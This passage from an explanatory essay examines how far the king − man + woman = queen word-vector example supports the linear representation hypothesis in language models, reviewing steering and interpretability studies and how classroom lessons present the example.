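The formula for the probabilities also reveals a problem with measuring angles. Multiplying the second entry of every word vector by 10 and dividing the second entry of every context vector by 10 leaves every dot product, and so every prediction, unchanged. But the angle between word offsets of (1, 0) and (1, 1) increases from 45 to 84 degrees, because the second offset becomes (1, 10). Offsets that are exactly parallel stay parallel, but the model's predictions don't determine how close to parallel the others are. The same rescaling works for skip-gram, so its training objective alone doesn't determine a figure such as the cosine of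 0.44 between woman − man and queen − king.

Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product (a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles) that reflects meaning. They require concepts that can vary independently to be at right angles. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and arrive at

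⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b,

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This amounts to rescaling the space until the vocabulary is equally spread out in every direction, and then measuring angles in the ordinary way. Their assumptions allow many other choices, and they acknowledge that they have no principle for picking this one.

Most of the 27 concepts they examined did come out nearly at right angles. This is weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, as Lee and colleagues explain. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such right angles occur "practically everywhere", even where they should not.

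#### What the test found

Park and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries. According to the paper's appendix, 18 of the 27 lists of word pairs came from BATS and most of the others from ChatGPT. They could use only words that are single tokens. "Princess", for example, is two tokens, so it has no vector of its own. This restriction reduced the male–female list to 11 pairs.

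For each concept, they estimated the direction g by averaging the offsets of all but one of its word pairs, then measured how far the remaining pair's offset extended along that average. They repeated this for every pair and compared the results with 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, including gender, the real pairs extended much farther along the direction than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

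The test doesn't search the vocabulary for an answer, so "queen" has no advantage from being one of the nearest words to "king", and "king" doesn't have to be excluded. The result is therefore better evidence of a gender direction than any number of correctly answered analogy questions.

However, random pairs are a weak baseline. Shuffling the pairs so that every country is matched with the wrong capital, for example, wouldn't change the average offset. Park and colleagues cite Fournier and colleagues, who used shuffled pairs as a control, but do not use that control themselves. For relations between two classes of words, their test may therefore detect only that the classes are separated in the vector space.

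#### Turning "king" into "queen"

Park and colleagues also tried steering. They collected 15 openings after which LLaMA-2's likeliest next word was "king", such as "Long live the", and added increasing amounts of the gender vector to the context vector:

| Amount added | Likeliest word after "Long live the" | After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | king | king |
| 0.1 | Queen | king |
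| 0.2 | queen | her |
| 0.3 | queen | woman |
| 0.4 | queen | woman |

This looks like king − man + woman = queen at work in a language model, but part of the result follows from the earlier measurement. The steering vector is C⁻¹g, so adding an amount t of it changes the log of P(queen) / P(king) by

t gᵀ C⁻¹ (γ(queen) − γ(king)),

which is t times the quantity that the test of parallel offsets measures. If queen − king extends along the gender direction, "queen" must gain on "king" in every context. What the experiment adds is that "queen" can overtake every other word as well, and that the change barely affects whether the model prefers "King" to "king". And since the intervention comes after the last layer, it shows nothing about how the model computes its answer.

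In their readout tests, Park and colleagues successfully used the direction from French to Spanish to tell French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. The gender direction did not help with that task. They did not report using the gender direction to tell texts about women from texts about men.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out two more limits. The method works only for concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, and one pair can fit several concepts, much as "mother" and "baby" did in the experiments of Peterson and colleagues.

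### Vector addition inside the layers

A transformer keeps a running contextual vector for each token, and every layer adds to it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a case in which one such addition acts like an offset.

In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-2 Medium, a small model by today's standards, for the capital of Poland, and checked after each layer which word the running vector would produce if the model stopped there. By layer 18, the word was "Poland". At layer 19, the feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) added a vector that changed the word to "Warsaw".

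The researchers saved that vector and used it in a text unrelated to capitals, a meaningless repetition of "table mug free China". When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model produced "Beijing". Across the whole set of countries, the model ranked the right capital first 21.3% of the time. With similar vectors, it ranked the capitalised form of a word first 53.5% of the time and the past tense of a verb first 7.8% of the time.

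These rates are modest, but the vector for capitals came from a single question about Poland, and the correct answer had to rank above everything else in the model's vocabulary. As in the unconstrained test, the model usually failed by repeating the country instead of giving its capital. The effect appeared only for relations that pair each word with one other, and only when the model had to recall an answer instead of copying it from the text.

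This is evidence for steering that the 2013 experiments could not provide, but it is not evidence that the model subtracts one word's vector from another's, since the network produced the added vector itself. None of the three main tasks was about gender.

### Analogies in part of the space

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tried the original arithmetic on the contextual vectors of Llama-2-7b. They suspected that these vectors hold so much other information, such as a word's spelling and first letter, that it obscures the word's meaning. If so, the parallelogram should be clearer in a subspace that represents meaning.

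Feucht and colleagues looked for such a part using attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Some heads copy the exact tokens of an earlier word, while others copy its meaning. Each head has a matrix that determines what it takes from a word's vector. The researchers added up the matrices of the 80 heads that are best at copying meaning, and multiplied each word's vector by the total before doing the arithmetic. The right word was the nearest neighbour of sums like Athens − Greece + China 47% of the time with the raw vectors, and 80% of the time after the multiplication.

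For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself does when given five examples and asked for the next capital. The heads that copy exact tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". The arithmetic did badly on opposites, as it does with static vectors. Adding up the matrices of all the heads was worse than using either set of heads for most tasks. Accuracy held with only 256 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the full space.

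Dropping dimensions can make any four words look like a parallelogram, as in flat drawings of word vectors. That doesn't explain this result, because the researchers used one matrix for every question in a task and built it from attention heads that earlier work had picked out for copying, not for analogies.

Their search differs from the 2013 one in two ways. It allows the input words as answers, which makes the task harder, and many of the errors on verb forms were input words. It also considers only the words in the task, which makes it easier. The gender category of the Google test set is built from 23 pairs, so the search has to pick "queen" from a few dozen words instead of hundreds of thousands. The 80% is therefore not comparable with the usual scores or with those of the unconstrained test, but it can be compared fairly with the 47%, which comes from the same search.

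Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, looked for arithmetic in six models while they worked on a task. Each prompt gave five examples, such as countries with their capitals, and then a question. The researchers reduced the running vectors to the 30 directions along which they vary most. Along each direction, they tried to predict the answer's coordinate from those of the question word q and the separator s (the punctuation just before the answer):

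answer = αq + βs + constant.

In the best three directions, the formula accounted for 65% to 99% of the variation, depending on the model and the task. With the answers shuffled, it accounted for 1% or 2%.

The paper takes king − man + woman as its inspiration, but its formula uses the separator's vector, which differs in every example, instead of an offset that is the same for every word pair. The separator comes right before the answer, where the model is already computing its output, so its vector may contain much of the answer. This would explain why antonyms fit the formula about as well as capitals do, although no fixed offset can turn both "up" into "down" and "down" into "up". Position could also explain the fit. The three tokens of one example share their place in the prompt, and a direction that encoded only that place could pass the test, since shuffling breaks the match.

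Lee and Vijayan also disturbed the last separator along the three best directions in five layers. Across four models and three tasks, this changed the answer at least 70% of the time in all but one case, while an equally large disturbance along the three worst directions changed it at most 25% of the time. The exception was Gemma on companies and their products, where the figures were 9% and 6%. So the best directions affect the output. But Lee and Vijayan counted any change of answer, and did not test whether the new answer was the one the formula predicts.

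### Days arranged in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched language models for concepts that no single direction can represent. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then grouped similar directions and examined the shapes the groups formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in order.

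A feature that needs two coordinates can sometimes be treated as two separate concepts, as with latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. The two coordinates of a circle are not independent, because a day at the far right of the circle can't also be at the top.

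To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. The researchers then moved the vector for the day in the question to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 has the same circles but could not use them for this task. It answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months correctly, about what guessing would give.

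Engels and colleagues also thought the circle of days might represent time continuously, because the phrase "very late on Monday" shifted the vector a little toward Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the days behave like seven separate points.

They moved the vector around the circle in equal steps, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. In prompts with clock times, changing the hour moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" moved it about as much as changing the hour did. Pushing the vector along the circle hardly affected the hour the model predicted for a train, but pushing it along a different direction, which separates early from late, changed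 the prediction by one or two hours. In nearly 50,000 web page excerpts that ended in the name of a day, the vectors clustered around the points for the seven days and left the gaps between them empty.

This removes the continuous ring but not the circular order, so the days still have no common offset. It is also a caution about vector arithmetic in general, because a computed point can lie on a line or curve through real examples even if the network never produces a vector there. The sum king − man + woman is such a point, as no word in the Google News vectors is very close to it.

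Lee and colleagues list other shapes that researchers have found, such as spirals for numbers in addition problems and concentric layers for a token's position in a kind of recurrent network.

### Wider meanings of "linear"

Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat plane within the larger space. They report that an early version of their paper led researchers to split the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every concept lies along a line, which the circles contradict. The second is that a network's state is a sum of separate pieces, one for each active concept, which can still be true if some pieces are two-dimensional.

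An ideal circle of seven days, centred on zero, shows how much depends on the definition:

| Meaning of "linear" | Does the circle of days qualify? |
|---|---|
| One offset leads from each day to the next | No, the offset turns by 51 degrees at every step |
| A weighted sum can detect a given day | Yes, it gives 1 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day |
| One matrix turns each day into the next | Yes, a rotation is multiplication by a matrix |
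| The days lie in a flat space of few dimensions | Yes, in a plane |

King and queen illustrate the first meaning, the only one the circle does not satisfy. The third meaning has some support in language models. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which a single matrix plus a constant vector maps countries to their capitals, but no such matrix works well for companies and their chief executives, even though the models get both sets of facts right. The relations that worked were those whose words often occur together in the training text.

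The choice of concept matters as much as the definition. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Readouts for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but readouts for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were right 99% of the time. Elhage and colleagues had already written that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

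The hypothesis is flexible enough to be defended against almost any result. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version, that all features are directions, "almost certainly false" for transformers, but finds plenty of evidence that some features are approximately directions. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute, because a defender can say that any counterexample wasn't one of the features in question. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations count as the same.

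Researchers who steer models often need less than the full hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) assumes only that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work, and *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, makes a similar defence. This position is reasonable for someone who tests each intervention, since a failed test would show where the approximation does not hold.

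*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal, and represents a set of categories as the corners of a solid shape. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats storing features along directions and reading them out linearly as separate requirements, and proves that a network can meet both and still hold exponentially more features than it has neurons. A network's limited number of neurons is therefore not an argument against the idea that it stores features as directions.

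### How much weight the word-vector example can bear

Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linearity should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data, and state whether it is about forming a representation or using it. For king − man + woman = queen, the model is Google's word2vec, the place is its only layer, the feature is gender, the data are pairs of words for people, and the claim is about forming a representation. That claim is roughly right, because the offsets are far more parallel than they would be by chance, but nobody would now call word2vec a language model.

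A transformer has static vectors only in the table that converts input tokens to vectors and in the word vectors at the output. The example is a reasonable guide to those vectors, and Park and colleagues did find a gender direction at the output. In the layers between, the vector for "queen" varies with the sentence and the layer, so a claim about it has to specify both. Feucht and colleagues had to put every word after a fixed phrase, such as "You will have to pay in" for currencies, and accuracy on currencies was much lower without it. They suggest that the model may not recognise a word like "real" as money when it stands alone.

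"Gender" can mean different things in different experiments. Lee and colleagues contrast Park's pairs of masculine and feminine nouns with a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to gender bias in sentences about, for instance, a nurse. A direction from "king" to "queen" need not be related to that feature.

The word2vec result may partly carry over to transformers, mainly because both learn from which words occur together, and the theory of parallel offsets starts from those statistics. Consistent with this, relations in language models are more likely to be linear when the related words often occur together. But the example only suggests predictions about transformers, which researchers have to test in transformers themselves. They have now tested parallel offsets and steering, with mixed results that depend on the relation, and those experiments are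 better to cite than the word2vec example.

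## What learners conclude from the example and how lessons could change

Someone who watches a video about king and queen, probably without having read the experiments on transformers, may conclude that language models store every concept as a direction. No study appears to have measured how often this happens. Researchers who tested classroom tools for teaching word vectors investigated other questions. The remaining evidence consists of course materials, which show what teachers present but not what learners believe afterwards, and one blogger's account of finding the example misleading.

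### What the classroom studies measured

*Interactive Visualizations of Word Embeddings for K-12 Students* (2022) describes a free browser tool that Bandyopadhyay, Xu and colleagues developed with David Touretzky of Carnegie Mellon University. The tool plots words in three dimensions. The gender axis is the average offset of ten pairs such as "uncle" and "aunt", and the age axis comes from pairs such as "father" and "son". The third axis shows how far each word is from a typical word for a person, so it reduces every other difference in meaning to one number.

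When a pupil enters king − man + woman, the tool marks the computed point in pink and the closest word, leaving out the three input words, in green. It also draws an arrow from "man" to "king" and another from "woman" to the pink point. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues write that rotating the plot makes it easy to confirm that the arrows are parallel. But they would be parallel whatever the vectors were, because

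(king − man + woman) − woman = king − man.

A pupil who typed "gravel" instead of "king" would see equally parallel arrows, so the evidence is the distance between the pink point and the green one, which the display can distort. For example, when asked "girl is to princess as woman is to what?", the tool returns "prince", even though "queen" looks much closer on the screen.

Two high school students and one undergraduate tried the tool. All three grasped the idea of analogy by arithmetic but had trouble writing their own analogies in the form A − B + C. They found "A is to B as C is to D" much easier, so the developers changed the tool to accept both. The developers don't report what the students thought the arithmetic showed.

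In a larger study, *Word2Vec4Kids* (Wiatrek, Verma and Martin, 2025), 38 pupils aged 11 to 14 at a Texas science and technology school used an app about word vectors for five to ten minutes. One of the app's games asks for the answer to "Athens - Greece + France" and offers four choices. Afterwards, 44.5% of the pupils answered all four multiple-choice questions correctly, while under 2% would be expected to do so by guessing.

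That rules out guessing but doesn't show how much the pupils learned from the app, because they hadn't answered the same questions before using it. Wiatrek and colleagues say they would add a pre-test in a future study. They don't report asking the pupils whether directions have meaning in a language model.

The closest thing to such a question was where "cow" would go on a map of emotions, and 87% of the pupils placed it correctly. The developers had built the map from pairs of positive and negative emotion words so that the two kinds would separate clearly. The result suggests that pupils can use a direction someone has constructed for them, but it doesn't show whether they think a network forms such directions by itself. At least one pupil connected the lesson on word vectors with a chatbot, asking during a discussion of word similarity, "ChatGPT uses this right?"

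To test what learners conclude from the king and queen arithmetic, researchers could randomly assign them to a lesson that includes it or to the same lesson with only lists of similar words. They could then ask both groups how likely it is that a language model stores gender as a direction. If 50% of one group and 65% of the other thought it likely, a study would need about 170 learners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group could see the arithmetic with the exclusion rule explained.

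A rise in learners' belief that language models represent concepts as directions wouldn't necessarily be a bad result, since models do seem to represent some concepts approximately this way. The study would also have to ask learners why they believed it and whether they thought it applied to every concept.

### From king and queen to "features are directions"

Some teaching material on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, places the example right next to the linear representation hypothesis. *Arc I Summary*, a recap from an online course, uses "king - man + woman ≈ queen" to illustrate that meaning has geometric structure. The next line is "Linear representation hypothesis: features are directions". The recap doesn't present the analogy as evidence for the hypothesis, but a reader could easily take it that way.

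*Representation Analysis, A Reading Path* (2026) presents eight papers, from the 2013 analogies to sparse autoencoders in 2023, as "one conjecture refined over a decade". The conjecture is that networks encode high-level concepts as directions. None of the eight is by Levy and Goldberg, Linzen, or the other researchers who tested the analogy method, so someone who followed the list would learn the 2013 result without its main criticisms.

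Northeastern University's *Week 4*, part of a course on interpretability, lists king and queen among its "classic examples" and explains the arithmetic with a sentence that begins "If concepts are linear directions". It credits the 2013 work as the origin of the idea. The course also assigns the paper by Feucht and colleagues, who tested the arithmetic inside a language model, and has students run their own test. Students compute a "pun direction" from sentences with and without puns, then check whether they can use it to identify puns in sentences they had set aside. This exercise is much better evidence about a language model than the classic example, because it uses the model's own vectors and new sentences.

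One learner, Lohmann, writes in *Linear Representation Hypotheses*, a set of slides for a book club, that a model that understands gender might represent "king" and "queen" as points whose difference is "a linear direction corresponding to the concept of 'gender'". The wording is cautious, but it omits the claim that makes the hypothesis testable, that other pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt", differ in the same direction. One set of slides can't show how common this omission is, or whether the example caused it.

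Other introductions present the hypothesis without word vectors. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (Nanda, 2022), a widely used reference for newcomers, calls "features as directions" a hypothesis and never mentions king and queen. Nanda argues for it from the matrix arithmetic that networks perform, not from analogies, and notes that it is much more specific than the claim that a network's internal state represents features in some form. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* starts from a 2020 paper on image-recognition networks and describes the claim that features correspond to directions as speculative.

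The Northeastern explanation goes from the hypothesis to the arithmetic: if concepts are directions, the sum should land near "queen". A learner who sees "queen" and concludes that concepts are directions is reasoning the other way, and how far that is justified depends on how often the search would return "queen" anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, puts this as

odds after = odds before × P(queen | direction) / P(queen | no direction).

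Suppose, with invented numbers, that the usual search returns "queen" 90% of the time when the vectors have a consistent gender direction, and 60% of the time when they only put related words close together. Seeing "queen" then multiplies the odds of a gender direction by 1.5, which raises someone's confidence in it from 50% to 60%. If vectors with a gender direction passed a different test 90% of the time, and vectors without one passed only 5% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds by 18 and raise the same person's confidence from 50% to about 95%. That result would still be about word2vec, and the person would need a further argument to apply it to a transformer.

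### Huber's case for dropping the example

Huber, who argued in 2019 that teachers should stop introducing word2vec with king and queen, also gives the closest thing to a first-hand account of how the example affects learners. Huber writes that reducing word2vec to this one example "has been very misleading" for Huber and, Huber believes, for many others. The arithmetic made it seem as though the program had learned what words mean. Huber had seen many courses and tutorials that left out the exclusion rule before learning about it from an online course by HSE, a university in Moscow.

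This is one person's recollection, and it concerns word2vec, not language models. Still, it describes a specific false belief, that the sum lands on "queen", and explains how ordinary lessons failed to correct it.

Huber gives three reasons for dropping the example. One is the exclusion rule, and another is the finding by Finley and colleagues that gender is an exception among relations between the meanings of ordinary words. The third is that researchers often tune a new method to a test set and then compare it with less carefully tuned older methods. That is a fair complaint about research, but it has little to do with whether a teacher should use king and queen.

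The other two objections are stronger reasons for changing the lesson than for abandoning it. A teacher can state the exclusion rule in a sentence and show a relation that fails. Huber's objection is hardest to answer when the example is the whole introduction. Huber does not object to the algorithm itself and encourages readers to experiment with word vectors.

Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean* (2024) describes a similar effect on the public, based on a journalist's observation rather than a measurement. It suggests that famous examples of word arithmetic have "only enhanced the aura around embeddings", which seem to hold what a language model "knows". The article also compares word vectors to a map on which related words cluster together, but whose coordinates refer only to one another, not to anything in the world. This comparison explains similarity well without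 any arithmetic.

Several teachers start with similarity too. Touretzky (2022), in *new visualization tool and tutorial for word embeddings*, recommends that students first play Semantris, a Google game in which they clear blocks by typing related words, and then ask how the game identifies related words. *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025) has students look up a word's nearest neighbours and explains the scores as cosine similarities. Purdue University's *A simple explanation of transformer embeddings + classroom activity* (2025) introduces a vector as a compressed description that keeps only the important information about a word. None of the three openings implies that meaning works by addition and subtraction, but teachers who want to explain directions will still have more to cover.

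### Lessons that keep the example

Carpentries Incubator's *Episode 3* (2024), a programming lesson for researchers, keeps the king and queen example and asks learners to find one analogy that works and one that doesn't. Its own example of a failure is doctor − hospital + school, which gives "guidance counselor" instead of the expected "teacher". The exercise is useful because it makes learners look for failures themselves.

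The lesson's explanation of its main example is less reliable. Learners print only the top answer, "queen", which the lesson describes as "just the closest embedding" in the model's vocabulary. But in the Google News vectors that the lesson uses, "king" is closer to the result of the calculation. The lesson also attributes the success of apple − apples + cars = car to spelling, but word2vec treats each word as a single unit and does not use its letters.

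An optional exercise at the end reveals more than its explanation suggests. Learners train word2vec on a small collection of old books and calculate king − man + woman again. The five best answers are "rich", "brave", "widow", "farmer" and "nursery". Yet "queen" is the word most similar to "king" alone, so in these vectors the nearest-neighbour baseline gives the right answer and the arithmetic does not.

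Carpentries Incubator attributes the difference in performance to the text and its size. Both probably matter, but how the text is prepared may matter too. Before training, the program deletes very common words, which in the software used here include "he", "she" and "her". It also deletes every word that begins with a capital letter, which removes most people's names. Levy and Goldberg found that female pronouns and women's names are among the main contexts that "woman" and "queen" share, so the lesson may delete much of the evidence from which word2vec could learn a gender direction. Learners could check this by training again with those words left in.

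Bond Lab's class slides on word meaning include an exercise to teach students that word-vector arithmetic is unreliable. Students subtract "dog" from "animal" to get a rough "is a kind of" offset, then add it to "queen". The results sometimes include broader categories such as "monarch" or "person" and sometimes don't, and Bond Lab calls this inconsistency "the teaching point". One reason for it, from Nava and Wyart's work on hierarchies, is that the step up to a broader category points in different directions in different parts of the hierarchy.

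A lesson can also overcorrect. Rasa tells learners that word analogies do not hold and sets an exercise asking them to confirm this for models like BERT. That wording gives away the expected answer. A learner could finish the lesson believing that vectors contain no meaningful directions, which is as wrong as believing that the sum exactly equals the vector for "queen".

### A suggested lesson

The example seems worth keeping where learners can run it themselves, because they learn more from its failures than from its success. No class has tried the lesson suggested here. It needs about an hour, the Gensim library and a set of ready-made vectors. The Google News vectors are the obvious choice, but a smaller GloVe set would do if the internet connection is slow.

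1. **Look at "king" alone.** Learners guess which words are most similar to "king", then print the top ten. They keep this list, because it shows what the search returns before any arithmetic.

2. **Print the whole list for king − man + woman.** Learners scale the three vectors to length 1, do the sum by hand and search with the finished vector, which leaves the input words in the list. They then run Gensim's usual one-line query and work out why the answers differ.

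3. **Try an unrelated pair.** Learners replace "man" and "woman" with "slow" and "fast", as Rasa did. In each list they subtract the similarity of "queen" from the similarity of "king". If the gender offset narrows that gap much more than the speed offset does, it is doing something specific to gender, even though "king" still wins.

4. **Compare many gender offsets.** The 23 gender pairs in the Google analogy test set give 253 pairs of offsets to compare. Learners compute the cosine for each and take the average. Then they shuffle the female words, as Fournier and colleagues did with their pairs, and repeat the calculation. A large fall in the average means that the vectors also record which female word belongs with which male one.

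5. **Choose a relation that should fail.** Opposites work well. Before running "up is to down as hot is to what?", learners predict the answer and explain why a single offset could or couldn't lead from every word to its opposite. They should include the input words here too, and check whether a correct answer was already the nearest neighbour of "hot".

6. **Ask what any of this shows about a language model.** Sheridan F. (2026), in *Simplex Group Meeting*, puts the right question on a slide directly beside the famous equation: "Is this true for LLM hidden states?" The next slide gives one reason why the answer isn't obvious, which is that words such as "northeastern" are several tokens long. Learners could finish by listing what they would have to measure inside a transformer to find out.

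The order matters because learners who see the neighbours of "king" before the sum already know that "queen" is a strong candidate. Comparing many offsets after the disappointing search then gives them a reason not to dismiss the idea of a gender direction altogether.

A short quiz, given before and after the lesson, would provide the comparison that Wiatrek and colleagues lacked:

| Statement | Answer after the lesson |
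|---|---|
| "Queen" is the closest word to king − man + woman in the Google News vectors. | False, "king" is closer. |
| Gender offsets point in more similar directions than random offsets do. | True for these vectors. |
| Every relation between words has its own offset. | False, and opposites are a counterexample. |
| ChatGPT stores gender as a direction. | The lesson can't settle this, because its vectors come from a different kind of model. |

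The last statement matters most for measuring the example's influence, because a learner who answers "true" and gives king and queen as the reason has inferred the statement from the example. No one has yet counted how many learners do this.

A ten-minute video is too short for six steps, but it can describe the result accurately. The presenter could say that "queen" is the closest word to king − man + woman when the three words in the question are excluded, and that the vectors come from an older and simpler program than the one behind ChatGPT.
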